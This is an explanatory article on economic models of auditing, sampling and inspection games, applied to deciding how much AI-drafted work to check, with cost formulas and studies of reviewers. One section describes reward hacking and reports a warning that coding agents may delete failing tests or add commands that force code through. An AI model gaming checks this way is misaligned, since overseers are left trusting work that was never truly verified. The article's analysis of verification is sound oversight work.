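# Economic models of auditing and inspection, and what they imply for checking AI outputs

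## What problem do models of auditing and inspection address?

Models of auditing and inspection describe situations in which one party, the inspectee, does some work or reports some fact, and another party, the inspector, decides how much of it to examine. Examination takes money and time, so the inspector rarely examines everything. For example, a tax authority examines only some returns, and an insurer sends an assessor to some claims and pays the others on trust. The models address how many items to examine, which ones, and what to do after finding a fault. An audit, also called an inspection or a check, is a costly examination that shows, perhaps imperfectly, whether an item is sound.

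Much of this theory takes the form of inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a mathematical model of an inspector verifying that an inspectee keeps to a legal obligation that the inspectee may have an interest in breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the applications. Other inspection problems involve no opponent. For example, the owner of a machine that botches one weld in a hundred faces only a problem of cost and statistics.

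The oldest source of these models is factory sampling, in which a buyer tests some parts from a lot and accepts or returns the whole lot based on the result. Work on arms control added an opponent in the 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests, while the other side may tamper with the stock being sampled. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Economists came to the subject through law enforcement and finance. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, weighed the harm from offences against the cost of catching offenders. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with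 Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party learns how a venture turned out and the other can find out only at a cost.

### The quantities, and an office with 1,000 reports

Suppose an office receives 1,000 drafted reports a week. A clerk can check a report against its sources for $20, and a faulty report that goes undetected costs the office an average of $500 in refunds, rework or a bad decision. Checking every report would cost $20,000 a week. That is more than the $10,000 the office would lose by checking none if 20 reports were faulty, but less than the $50,000 it would lose if 100 were. The office doesn't know how many are faulty until it has checked some of them.

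Some drafters can also cheat by skipping the work and sending in something plausible, which saves them $50. If the office catches this, the drafter loses the saving and pays another $450, ending up $450 worse off than if they had done the work.

| Symbol | Quantity | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| q | Violation rate: the share of items that are faulty or dishonest (the error rate, when nobody chose the faults) | Unknown; 20 faulty reports in 1,000 make 2% |
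| p | Audit probability: the chance that the inspector audits a given item | The office's choice; 200 checks a week make 20% |
| d | Detection probability: the chance that an audit of a faulty item reveals the fault | 100% in the base case |
| c | Cost of one audit | $20 |
| L | Loss to the inspector when a faulty item passes unnoticed | $500 |
| g | Gain to the inspectee from an undetected violation | $50 |
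| F | Penalty the inspectee pays when caught, besides losing the gain | $450 |

The office catches a faulty report with probability p × d, since it must both pick the report and notice the fault. With a less attentive clerk (d = 75%) and 200 checks a week, which cost $4,000, it has a 15% chance of catching any one faulty report. In a week with 20 faulty reports, it catches three on average and misses 17. These escaped errors, the faults still present after all checking is done, cost $8,500. The total cost is $12,500, compared with $10,000 for not checking. In a week with 100 faulty reports, the same rule misses 85 and the total cost is $46,500, compared with $50,000 for not checking. (These sums assume that the office can repair a fault for free once it finds it.) An audit rule that saves money at one violation rate can lose money at another, so the relation between p and q matters throughout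 the theory.

A drafter who cheats successfully gains $50 and does $500 of damage, so the drafter's gain does not equal the office's loss. The early inspection games were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side won the other lost. Von Stengel credits Michael Maschler, who extended Dresher's work in the 1960s, with dropping that assumption. This change matters in settings like an office because both sides may prefer honest work with few audits to frequent cheating with frequent penalties.

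### Three questions that separate the models

The most important distinction is whether faults are accidental or deliberate. A tired drafter who misreads a table makes the same mistakes whether or not a clerk will look, so q is a number for the office to estimate. A drafter who skips work to save $50 has a reason to consider p first. In that case q depends on p, and last month's violation rate may be a poor guide to what will happen after the office changes its audit policy. A random sample measures mistakes well if they turn up anywhere in the pile, but a cheat can put the bad work where the clerk seldom looks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) makes this distinction. It treats inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test that becomes a game because an inspectee with something to hide can manipulate the data.

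Models also differ in whether the inspector can commit to an audit rule, which means announcing it and being believed even when following it later looks wasteful. Suppose the office announces that it will check 200 reports a week at random, at $20 each, and the drafter believes this and does all the work honestly. The checks then find nothing, and the office could save $4,000 a week by quietly stopping. A drafter who works this out has no reason to believe the announcement. A statute or a contract with an outside auditor may provide commitment. Without it, the usual prediction is a mixed equilibrium, in which both parties randomise and neither gains by changing its own probabilities. Von Stengel works out the value of commitment in a game with a limited number of inspections. The inspector uses the same randomised schedule with or without commitment, but with it the inspectee obeys the rules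 for as long as inspections remain, instead of violating them some of the time. Commitment makes no difference with the tired drafter, because announcing an audit rule doesn't change that drafter's error rate.

An audit can also make mistakes. It can miss a fault, which the model represents as a d below 100%, or it can raise a false alarm over sound work, which in the office would mean charging an honest drafter $450. Several classic models assume that neither error occurs. Townsend's verification reveals the truth without error, and in von Stengel's game an inspection that coincides with a violation always catches it. In their history of the arms-control work, Avenhaus and colleagues note that the test-ban studies of 1961 to 1968 paid less attention to measurement uncertainty. After 1968, the models needed statistical decision theory to deal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's accounting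 for nuclear material, where a shortfall in the books can mean theft or just an imprecise scale.

### Language models, rewards and checks

The office's drafter may be a language model, a program that developers build by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next in a large body of text. It produces reports, answers or computer code by making such predictions repeatedly. The results are quite reliably fluent but less reliably true, since a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one.

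Developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model generates an output, some procedure assigns it a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring procedure is in effect an audit, and because training repeats this cycle an enormous number of times, each audit has to use few resources.

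Audits that take little effort tend to be weak checks, which are tests that faulty work can pass. A program that confirms that every paragraph of a report carries a citation is a weak check. A strong check takes a lot of effort, and its result counts as the truth. Having a clerk open and read each cited source comes close to a strong check. Reward hacking occurs when a trained model earns a high score on its check without doing the intended task, for example by attaching real citations to claims that the cited works do not support.

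Software offers clear cases because programmers run automatic tests on nearly everything. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) covers a guide that GitHub, the largest host of computer code, issued in May 2026 for people who review the work of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The guide warns that code can pass every test and still be wrong, for example because it lacks a permission check in a part of the program that the tests never reach. It also warns that an agent whose code fails the tests may delete them, or add a command that lets the code through anyway. The first problem is an ordinary failure of a weak check, with d below 100%, while deleting the tests disables the check altogether. Deleting the tests resembles reward hacking, though a reviewer who sees only the finished code cannot tell whether training produced this behavior.

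### How much AI-made work there is to judge

Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which must be accepted before the changes become part of the program. In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first drafts of about 110 million pull requests on GitHub, according to @IT's report on GitHub's annual survey, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. At the office's price of $20 a check, examining all 110 million would cost $2.2 billion a month.

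People do not examine every one of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. In the notation above, p fell for the human check and rose for the cheaper automated one. The detection probability may also have fallen, since the share of pull requests that received a review with a written comment dropped from about 39% to about 21%.

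The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also caution that such measures miss many defects, and an error that nobody has noticed would not appear in them. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its figures show what can happen, not the industry average.

Estimates of q itself are worse. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents judged about one in four incoming changes to be low-quality or AI-generated (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). That figure cannot serve as an error rate because it also counts sound AI-generated changes. About a quarter of the maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code, so they had little means of refining their guess.

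Opinions on what to do about this tend toward extremes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people embedded at every step. StrongDM, a software company, has instructed its agents that humans must not review code. Roughly, the first camp recommends a human check with probability p = 0, and the second recommends p = 1. The economic models mostly deal with the values in between and the conditions under which either extreme is right.

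### Three sources of faults in AI output

A report from an AI system can be faulty for quite different reasons, and the clerk who finds the fault may be unable to tell which one applies.

A report may come from an unreliable model that gets some share of its reports wrong. Its developers have finished training it, and its settings no longer change. The model does not save $50 by making an error or lose $450 when the clerk notices, so g and F have no role and q is simply its error rate. It may make more errors in arithmetic than in summaries, but checking more of its reports does not change how it drafts the next one.

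The output being checked may come from a model under training. The result of each check then feeds into the reward, so checking changes later outputs. Training against a strong check tends to remove the faults, but training against a weak one favours whatever passes, whether or not it is sound. This can happen without any intention on the model's part, because the algorithm reinforces what scored well. The violation rate therefore depends on p and d, as it does with a cheating drafter, but through repeated adjustment of the model's settings rather than anyone's comparison of $50 with $450. Economists derived their results for people who calculate, and it is far from obvious whether those results also hold for a model under training.

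The fault may instead come from a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells the output. Such a company can save computing costs by answering with a smaller model than the one its customer pays for, or by skipping part of the work. It has a bank account and a reputation, so g and F are real sums of money, and its managers can study the customer's audit policy and respond to it. The original theory was developed for this kind of inspectee. The company's reports will also contain the model's honest errors, alongside the faults caused by deliberate cost-cutting.

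Suppose the office checks 10% of its reports, finds 6% of those faulty, and then doubles its checking to 20%. If an unreliable model writes the reports, the share of checked reports found faulty stays near 6% and the office catches twice as many. If a company that had been cutting corners writes them, the share may fall because cheating is no longer profitable. If the writer is a model that is trained on the results of the checks, the share may also fall, either because the drafts have improved or because the remaining faults are ones the clerk does not notice.

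## When is checking worth its cost if errors do not depend on being checked?

When the drafter is an unreliable model, checking does not change its error rate q, so the office only has to compare two sums. A check costs c. With probability q the report is faulty, and the check then saves the office the loss L. Checking pays on average when

q × L > c, or equivalently q > c/L.

The break-even error rate is c/L, which is 4% for a $20 check and a $500 loss. If 2% of the reports are faulty, a $20 check prevents an average loss of $10. If 10% are faulty, it prevents an average loss of $50.

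Real checks save less than this. A clerk who notices only a share d of the faults prevents the loss only in that share of cases, and someone then has to repair each fault, at a cost R. A check of a faulty report therefore saves d × (L − R) on average, and the rule becomes

q > c / (d × (L − R)).

A clerk who notices 75% of faults raises the office's break-even rate from 4% to 5.3%. If each repair also costs $100, the rate rises to 6.7%. So the office has less reason to pay for an inattentive clerk's checks, even though more faults get past that clerk. (If a repair costs more than the fault does, checking never pays.)

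L is the hardest number to find. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calls the rule simple and sound but points out that most of the cost of a defective part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. However, the rule does not always need an exact figure. With q at 10% and perfect, free repair, a $20 check pays whenever a fault costs more than $200, and a manager may be confident of that without knowing whether the true figure is $500 or $5,000.

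### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming made this rule well known among factory managers in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. He argued against inspecting a sample from each delivery. Instead, he advised inspecting every part if the share of defective parts is above the break-even rate, and none if it is below.

The reason lies in how the total cost depends on the audit probability p. For each report, the office's expected cost is

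q × L + p × [c − q × d × (L − R)].

The bracket does not contain p. If it is negative, every additional check lowers the total, so the office should go on until it has checked everything. If it is positive, every check adds to the total, including the first. For 1,000 reports, with perfect detection and free repair, the sums are:

| Error rate | Check none | Check half | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
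| 2% | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 4% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |

Checking half always costs the average of the two extremes, so it can never be cheaper than both.

Inspecting a sample can protect a buyer mostly from defects in the sample itself. In Baudin's example, a factory receives 1,000 units of a component every day from a supplier with three known defectives in the last million. Without any inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defective unit. Inspecting 260 of the 1,000 units and finding them all sound raises that to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%. After a million units, a few hundred more sound ones give the factory very little information about the rest of the delivery.

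Deming's examples show how far practice can depart from the rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his case of a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Finding and replacing a bad circuit in a finished set cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Testing wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05%, so an error rate of 0.1% justified checking every transaction.

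The television example assumes that the company finds every defect before the product leaves, which is seldom true of AI-written reports. Deming supposed that the company tests every finished product, and that the product fails if and only if it contains a bad part. L is then a repair bill that the company can look up. A wrong figure in a report causes no such obvious failure, so the error may reach a customer and remain uncorrected, and the office may never learn how much it cost.

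The rule also applies only if q is known and stable. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to confirm that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance around a steady level. Those checks are for estimating q, and how many are needed is a separate problem. Sampling can also make sense when faults come in clusters. If one corrupted source file spoils a whole batch of reports, the first fault the clerk finds is evidence about all the other reports, and the office can then decide what to do with them.

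An office that looks only at the average error rate can also check too much. Suppose half the reports contain arithmetic, and the model gets 8% of those wrong, while the other half are summaries with an error rate of 1%. The average is 4.5%, which would lead the office to check everything, at $20 a report. If it checks only the arithmetic reports, it spends $20 on each of those and can expect to lose $5 to errors on each summary, for an average cost of $12.50 a report. The office then checks only half its reports because it applies the all-or-none rule to each kind separately.

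### How long to check each report

A clerk can also decide how long to look at a report, and a longer look finds more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, models this decision with search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman's exponential detection law describes a steady search by someone who has no idea where the target is. If a fault is there, the chance of finding it within t minutes is

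d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find a fault that is present. If κ is 5 minutes, the clerk finds 63% of faults within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each further 5 minutes finds 63% of whatever is left, so the returns keep shrinking.

Lijo measures everything in minutes of work, including the loss L from a fault that escapes and the cost R of repairing one that does not. A check of t minutes then has the expected cost

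t + q × [d(t) × R + (1 − d(t)) × L].

To find the best t, consider a clerk who has looked for t minutes. The chance that the draft was faulty and the clerk has still not found the fault is q × e^(−t/κ). If so, each further minute of searching has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding it, which would save L − R minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving exceeds one minute, so the clerk should stop when

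q × e^(−t/κ) = κ / (L − R).

The right-hand side is the break-even rate for this kind of checking, q*. It has the same form as the earlier rule, with the mean search time in place of the price of a check. Solving for t gives

t = κ × ln(q/q*)

if q is above q*, and no checking at all if it is below.

The left-hand side of the stopping condition, q × e^(−t/κ), is also the share of drafts that still contain a fault when they leave the clerk's desk. The clerk stops when this share equals q*, which depends only on search time, loss and repair cost. The share is therefore the same whether the drafter is poor or fairly good.

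Lijo's example has a mean search time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 600 minutes (ten hours to undo the damage). The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give:

| Error rate of the drafts | Checking time | Share of faults found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Expected total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 min |
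| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | none | 5 | 3.0 min |

When a drafter that is wrong 2% of the time replaces one that is wrong 30% of the time, the clerk spends over 13 minutes less checking each draft, so the customer sees as many errors as before. The customer sees fewer errors only when the drafter's error rate drops below 0.85%, because the clerk has then stopped checking and can't cut back any further.

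Because checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking by κ × ln 10, or 11.5 minutes here, provided that the drafts are still worth checking afterwards. If the stakes are high enough to put q* below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first improvement adds 9 percentage points to a test score and the second adds only 0.9.

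To reduce escaped errors while checking continues, the office must lower q*, and the practical way to do that is to make errors easier to find. If the drafter links each figure to the line it came from and this halves the mean search time to 2.5 minutes, q* falls to 0.42% and half as many errors escape. A larger L would also lower q*, because it justifies a longer search, but few offices would want to increase the loss from an error.

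Koopman showed in 1957 that the best way to spread search effort over many places leaves every searched place with the same chance of a miss. Lijo applies this result to one place, the draft, and does not claim the mathematics is new.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. The model allows at most one important fault per draft, while a long report may contain several. It also assumes that repairs work and that the clerk raises no false alarms, knows the true error rate, and spends the planned time on the whole draft. The clerk must also count the full loss L, including any part that falls on someone else. In a variant where the clerk stops at the first fault, the escape rate is 0.84% when q is 2%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the drafter is better.

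The result depends most on the exponential law. Under two other detection curves that Lijo tried, checking time no longer followed the logarithm and the escape rate changed with q. A checklist with a definite end would also depart from the exponential law, since a clerk who has completed it has nothing left to search. The flat escape rate is therefore best treated as a tendency. Checkers who respond sensibly to better drafts will check less, which offsets some of the improvement, and the size of the offset depends on how their chance of finding a fault grows with time.

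This makes it harder to interpret what happened at the software company that He and colleagues followed, where the share of changes that got a human review fell while the share that developers later reversed stayed flat. Reviewers could have produced that pattern by correctly cutting back as the drafts improved, or by cutting back too far if nobody had yet noticed the errors.

### What it costs to trust the drafter too much

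Suppose the clerk thinks that the drafts are better than they are, and puts the error rate at q/m when it is really q. The clerk then searches for κ × ln(q/(m × q*)) minutes, which is κ × ln m minutes too few. The escape rate rises from q* to m × q*. Each additional escaped error costs L − R minutes, and since q* × (L − R) equals κ, the additional errors cost κ × (m − 1) minutes per draft. Subtracting the time saved leaves a net loss of

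κ × (m − 1 − ln m).

For a clerk who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten, with κ at 5 minutes, this comes to 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3), or 33.5 minutes per draft. If the true rate is 10% and the clerk believes it is 1%, the check takes less than a minute instead of more than 12, and 85 drafts in 1,000 go out with an error instead of 8.5. Timing the clerk would show a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, including the time no longer spent on repairs. The losses from the extra errors appear later, often in another department.

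Distrust does much less harm than over-trust. A clerk who overestimates the error rate tenfold searches 11.5 minutes too long but catches more faults, so the net loss is 7 minutes. The time wasted on excess checking grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the clerk misjudges the rate, while the number of errors that escape through over-trust grows in proportion to that factor. The harm from over-trust is limited, because a clerk who believes the rate is below q* stops checking, and trusting the drafts even more makes no further difference. When the true rate is 5%, for example, the net loss from a tenfold underestimate is about 16 minutes instead of 33.5.

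These amounts depend on the exponential law, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a checker who over-trusts the drafter spends no more time than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, as a reviewer of drafts. The reviewer received short financial briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from company filings published after the reviewer's training data was collected, so it could not have learned them in training. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped.

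The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each escaped error lost 10 hours. A full check of nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. The whole study had 540 separate sessions. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside registry.

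In one part of the study, the reviewer had a fixed number of lookups. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught more than a ninth of the errors because the reviewer was better than chance at picking the suspicious line. The returns diminished, as Koopman's law predicts, although the exponential curve fitted only a little better than a straight line.

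In another part, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. The reviewer looked up more lines on average as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either none or all nine, rather than the graded amount that the search model recommends. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. It checked every line in 54% of the reviews at 5%, and in all of them from 10% upward. In effect, the reviewer followed Deming's rule, switching from no checks to full checks near the 4.5% error rate that its instructions implied.

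Deming's rule was not quite the right one here, because a single lookup did better than either a full check or no check. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an expected loss of about 20, for a total of 23, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check. At 2%, the advantage of a single lookup was less than a minute. The reviewer therefore lost little by treating the choice as all or nothing, but the example shows that the rule for how many items to check does not determine how thoroughly to check each one.

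The test of over-trust used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When Lijo stated this rate truthfully, the reviewer always checked something and no brief went out with a wrong figure. When he stated it as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, for each brief the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage.

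Telling the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing. Errors got through only because the model checked too little, since it corrected the error whenever a review included the line that exposed it.

The study has one author and tests one reviewer model, whose prompt stated the costs. A reviewer told that the error rate is 3% is calculating correctly if it stops checking, because the break-even rate is 4.5%. The result is best seen as a warning about putting an optimistic error rate into a reviewer's instructions. It does not show that AI reviewers are naturally too trusting, and it provides no direct evidence about people. The errors were also planted, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had hoped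 to compare the two, but the drafting model made no errors in 140 unaltered briefs.

The experiment could not test the prediction of a flat escape rate. Nine lookups covered every figure, so a full check caught every error, and escapes fell to zero wherever the reviewer checked. Testing the prediction would require a task in which even a long search can miss errors.

For people, Lijo points to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants, on a task the experimenters chose because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using the AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth less than about 47 minutes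 of a consultant's time. Over-trust would explain this result. But consultants with an accurate view of the AI might also have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them.

### Choosing whether to delegate as well as how much to check

At work, too, the person who checks often bears only part of the loss. If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes but the clerk loses only 60 of them, the clerk's break-even rate in Lijo's example is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. A clerk who judged their own losses correctly would then send out drafts with a 9% error rate unchecked.

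Such a clerk may also be able to choose whether to use the AI at all. The time spent checking a draft limits how much time the AI can save, however fast it works. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, an evaluation of AI models on professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If someone reviews every output, even a perfect and instantaneous model can make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

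Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the two decisions into one model. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and decides how much effort to spend on checking the AI's output. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand and may still get it wrong. Let a be the chance that the AI succeeds, w the chance that the worker does, and d the chance that the worker's check reveals an AI error. Delegation then succeeds with probability

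a + (1 − a) × d × w.

In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and a worker alone succeeds 75% of the time. A worker who delegates to the AI and catches half of its errors succeeds 78% of the time. A worker who catches fewer than 38% of them would do better working alone.

The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and the payoff is linear in the probability of delegating. As with Deming's rule, linearity makes an extreme choice best, so the worker delegates either always or never. The worker therefore does the task by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. Two workers with nearly the same ability can work quite differently if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between these options.

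The employer usually has more at stake in a correct result than the worker does, and only part of the worker's effort counts against the employer's payoff. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and 30% of the worker's effort counts against the employer's payoff. For a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and needs 2 units of effort to do the task by hand, delegating without checking saves those 2 units but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4. The worker therefore gains 0.6 overall. The employer loses 2.6 from the additional failures and gains 0.6 from the saved effort, so it is 2 units worse off.

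A better AI system can make this problem worse. Suppose another poor checker can do the task by hand at a cost of just 1 unit, with a 75% success rate. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without checking would save the worker 1 unit but cost 1.4, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating costs the worker only 0.7, so the worker switches. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1 unit on balance.

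This cannot happen in Lijo's model, where a better drafter leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged for a while and then reduces it. The results differ because Lijo's clerk always starts from the AI's draft and counts the whole loss, while the worker in Huang and colleagues' model may be giving up more reliable work by hand and counts only their own share of the loss. Lijo's model is the closer fit for an office that already uses AI for all its drafts and whose checkers answer for the consequences, while Huang and colleagues' model is closer for one that has just given its staff an AI tool and judges them by their output.

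Both models imply that the ability to find errors becomes more valuable once an AI does the drafting, but Huang and colleagues find an exception. A small improvement in checking skill can lead a worker to delegate work they had been doing by hand, while that skill is still too low to make up for the AI's errors. Mistaken beliefs about the AI also have wider effects in their model than in Lijo's, since a worker who overrates it may delegate tasks that were better done by hand, as well as checking too little. A worker who underrates it does more by hand, which avoids some losses but also misses some gains. If the employer can observe checking, paying for it directly narrows the range of conditions under which delegation is harmful.

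These results come from a model of one worker and one task, in which skills never change and nobody learns from past errors. Huang and colleagues apply it to the records of one clinician reading X-rays, to show how its parameters could be estimated from data. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI's predictions. The clinician's readings matched the experts' on every finding in about 17 of 38 cases without the AI and 15 with it, and the AI's own readings matched in 14. The two-case difference could easily be chance, although hasty checking would also fit these numbers. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test.

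## How many checks does it take to learn the error rate, and when can checking be reduced?

An office can use the break-even rule only if it knows whether its error rate q is above or below 4%. It can find this out with random audits, and it can calculate how many it needs.

A random audit finds a fault with probability q × d, because the report must be faulty and the clerk must notice. It comes back clean with probability 1 − qd, so n independent audits all come back clean with probability (1 − qd)^n. To have 95% confidence of finding at least one fault, the office sets this probability to 5%. In general,

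n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − qd).

For an error rate of 4% and a clerk who misses nothing, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.96) = 73.4, so the office needs 74 audits, which cost $1,480. If none of them finds a fault, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%, meaning that a drafter with a rate of 4% or higher would pass all 74 less than one time in 20. If the clerk notices only 75% of faults, the office needs 99 audits without a fault found to reach the same confidence.

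The formula doesn't include the total number of reports, because a random draw has the same 4% chance of finding a faulty one in a pile of a thousand or a million. The size of the pile matters only because the clerk doesn't check the same report twice, so each sound report removed slightly raises the share of faulty ones left. The office would need 62 clean audits for a pile of 200 reports, 71 for 1,000 and 74 for a million. In principle, 74 audits could also put a limit on the average error rate of the 110 million pull requests that AI agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026, but that average would hardly help anyone decide which ones to check. An office that wants separate limits for arithmetic reports and summaries needs about 74 clean audits of each.

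For small rates, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. With a perfect clerk, the formula then becomes about n = 3/q, which statisticians call the rule of three. This means n clean audits put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean audits give an upper limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. Sampling becomes impractical when the rate must be shown to be very low. If one fault could cost $20 million, a $20 check breaks even at an error rate of one in a million, and the office would need three million clean audits to show that it could safely stop checking.

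Measuring the error rate q takes many more audits than showing that it is below some limit. A 95% margin of error of e requires roughly q(1 − q) × (1.96/e)² audits. To measure a rate of 4% to within one percentage point, the office needs about 1,475 audits, which is more than a week's output. If the clerk is inattentive, the office will be estimating q × d instead of q.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole lot

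A test that requires a clean sample fails many good drafters. A drafter with a 1% error rate passes 74 audits without a fault only 48% of the time. Checking more reports lets the office be more lenient. If it checks 117 and allows one fault, a drafter with a 4% error rate still passes less than 5% of the time, but one with a 1% error rate passes 67% of the time.

Acceptance sampling applies such tests to deliveries of goods, called lots. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) developed plans that protect the buyer from bad lots while minimizing the expense of inspection. A lot passes if a random sample from it contains no more than a set number of defective items. Otherwise, the buyer returns the lot or has every item inspected.

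Deming objected that a sample reveals little about the rest of the lot, which is true when every lot comes from the same steady process. But sampling can save money when quality varies between lots. Suppose the error rate is 1% in half of the office's weeks and 10% in the other half, and the office can't tell in advance which kind of week it faces. Checking nothing costs $27,500 a week on average, and checking everything costs $20,000. Checking 117 reports, and the rest only if more than one of those is faulty, costs about $15,500. The office almost always detects a bad week this way, and it avoids a full inspection in two thirds of the good ones.

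### Dodge's continuous plan

Reports may also arrive in a steady stream, with no natural lots. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for production lines that adjusts the amount of inspection as results come in. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
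3. When one of these is faulty, go back to inspecting every item.

Suppose the office sets i to 74 and f to 10%, and the drafter's true error rate is 2%. The clerk has to check 173 reports on average before 74 in a row are sound. After that, each new report has a 10% × 2% = 0.2% chance of being both checked and faulty, so the sampling phase lasts 500 reports on average, of which the clerk checks 50. Over a full cycle of 673 reports, the clerk checks 223, or 33%. The general formula for the share checked is

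f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^i).

If the clerk misses nothing and the office repairs every fault it finds, the share of reports that go out faulty is q times the share not checked:

| True error rate | Share of reports checked | Share going out faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 19% | 0.81% |
| 2% | 33% | 1.34% |
| 2.8% | 48% | 1.47% |
| 4% | 70% | 1.22% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 0.04% |

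Customers see the most errors when the drafter is mediocre. A bad drafter hardly ever produces 74 sound reports in a row, so the clerk checks nearly everything. The highest value in the last column, 1.47%, is the plan's average outgoing quality limit, which holds for any steady error rate, known or not. The plan moves towards Deming's all-or-none rule without an estimate of q, but it wastes some checks. At an error rate of 2%, it costs about $13.30 per report in checks and losses, compared with $10 for not checking.

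The fraction f determines how quickly the office notices that the drafter has gotten worse. If the error rate jumps to 10% during the sampling phase, 100 reports pass on average before a check finds a fault, and nine faulty ones go out in the meantime. The office must wait for 299 reports to be 95% sure of noticing, by the same formula as before with f × q in place of q × d. Dodge used this calculation to choose f.

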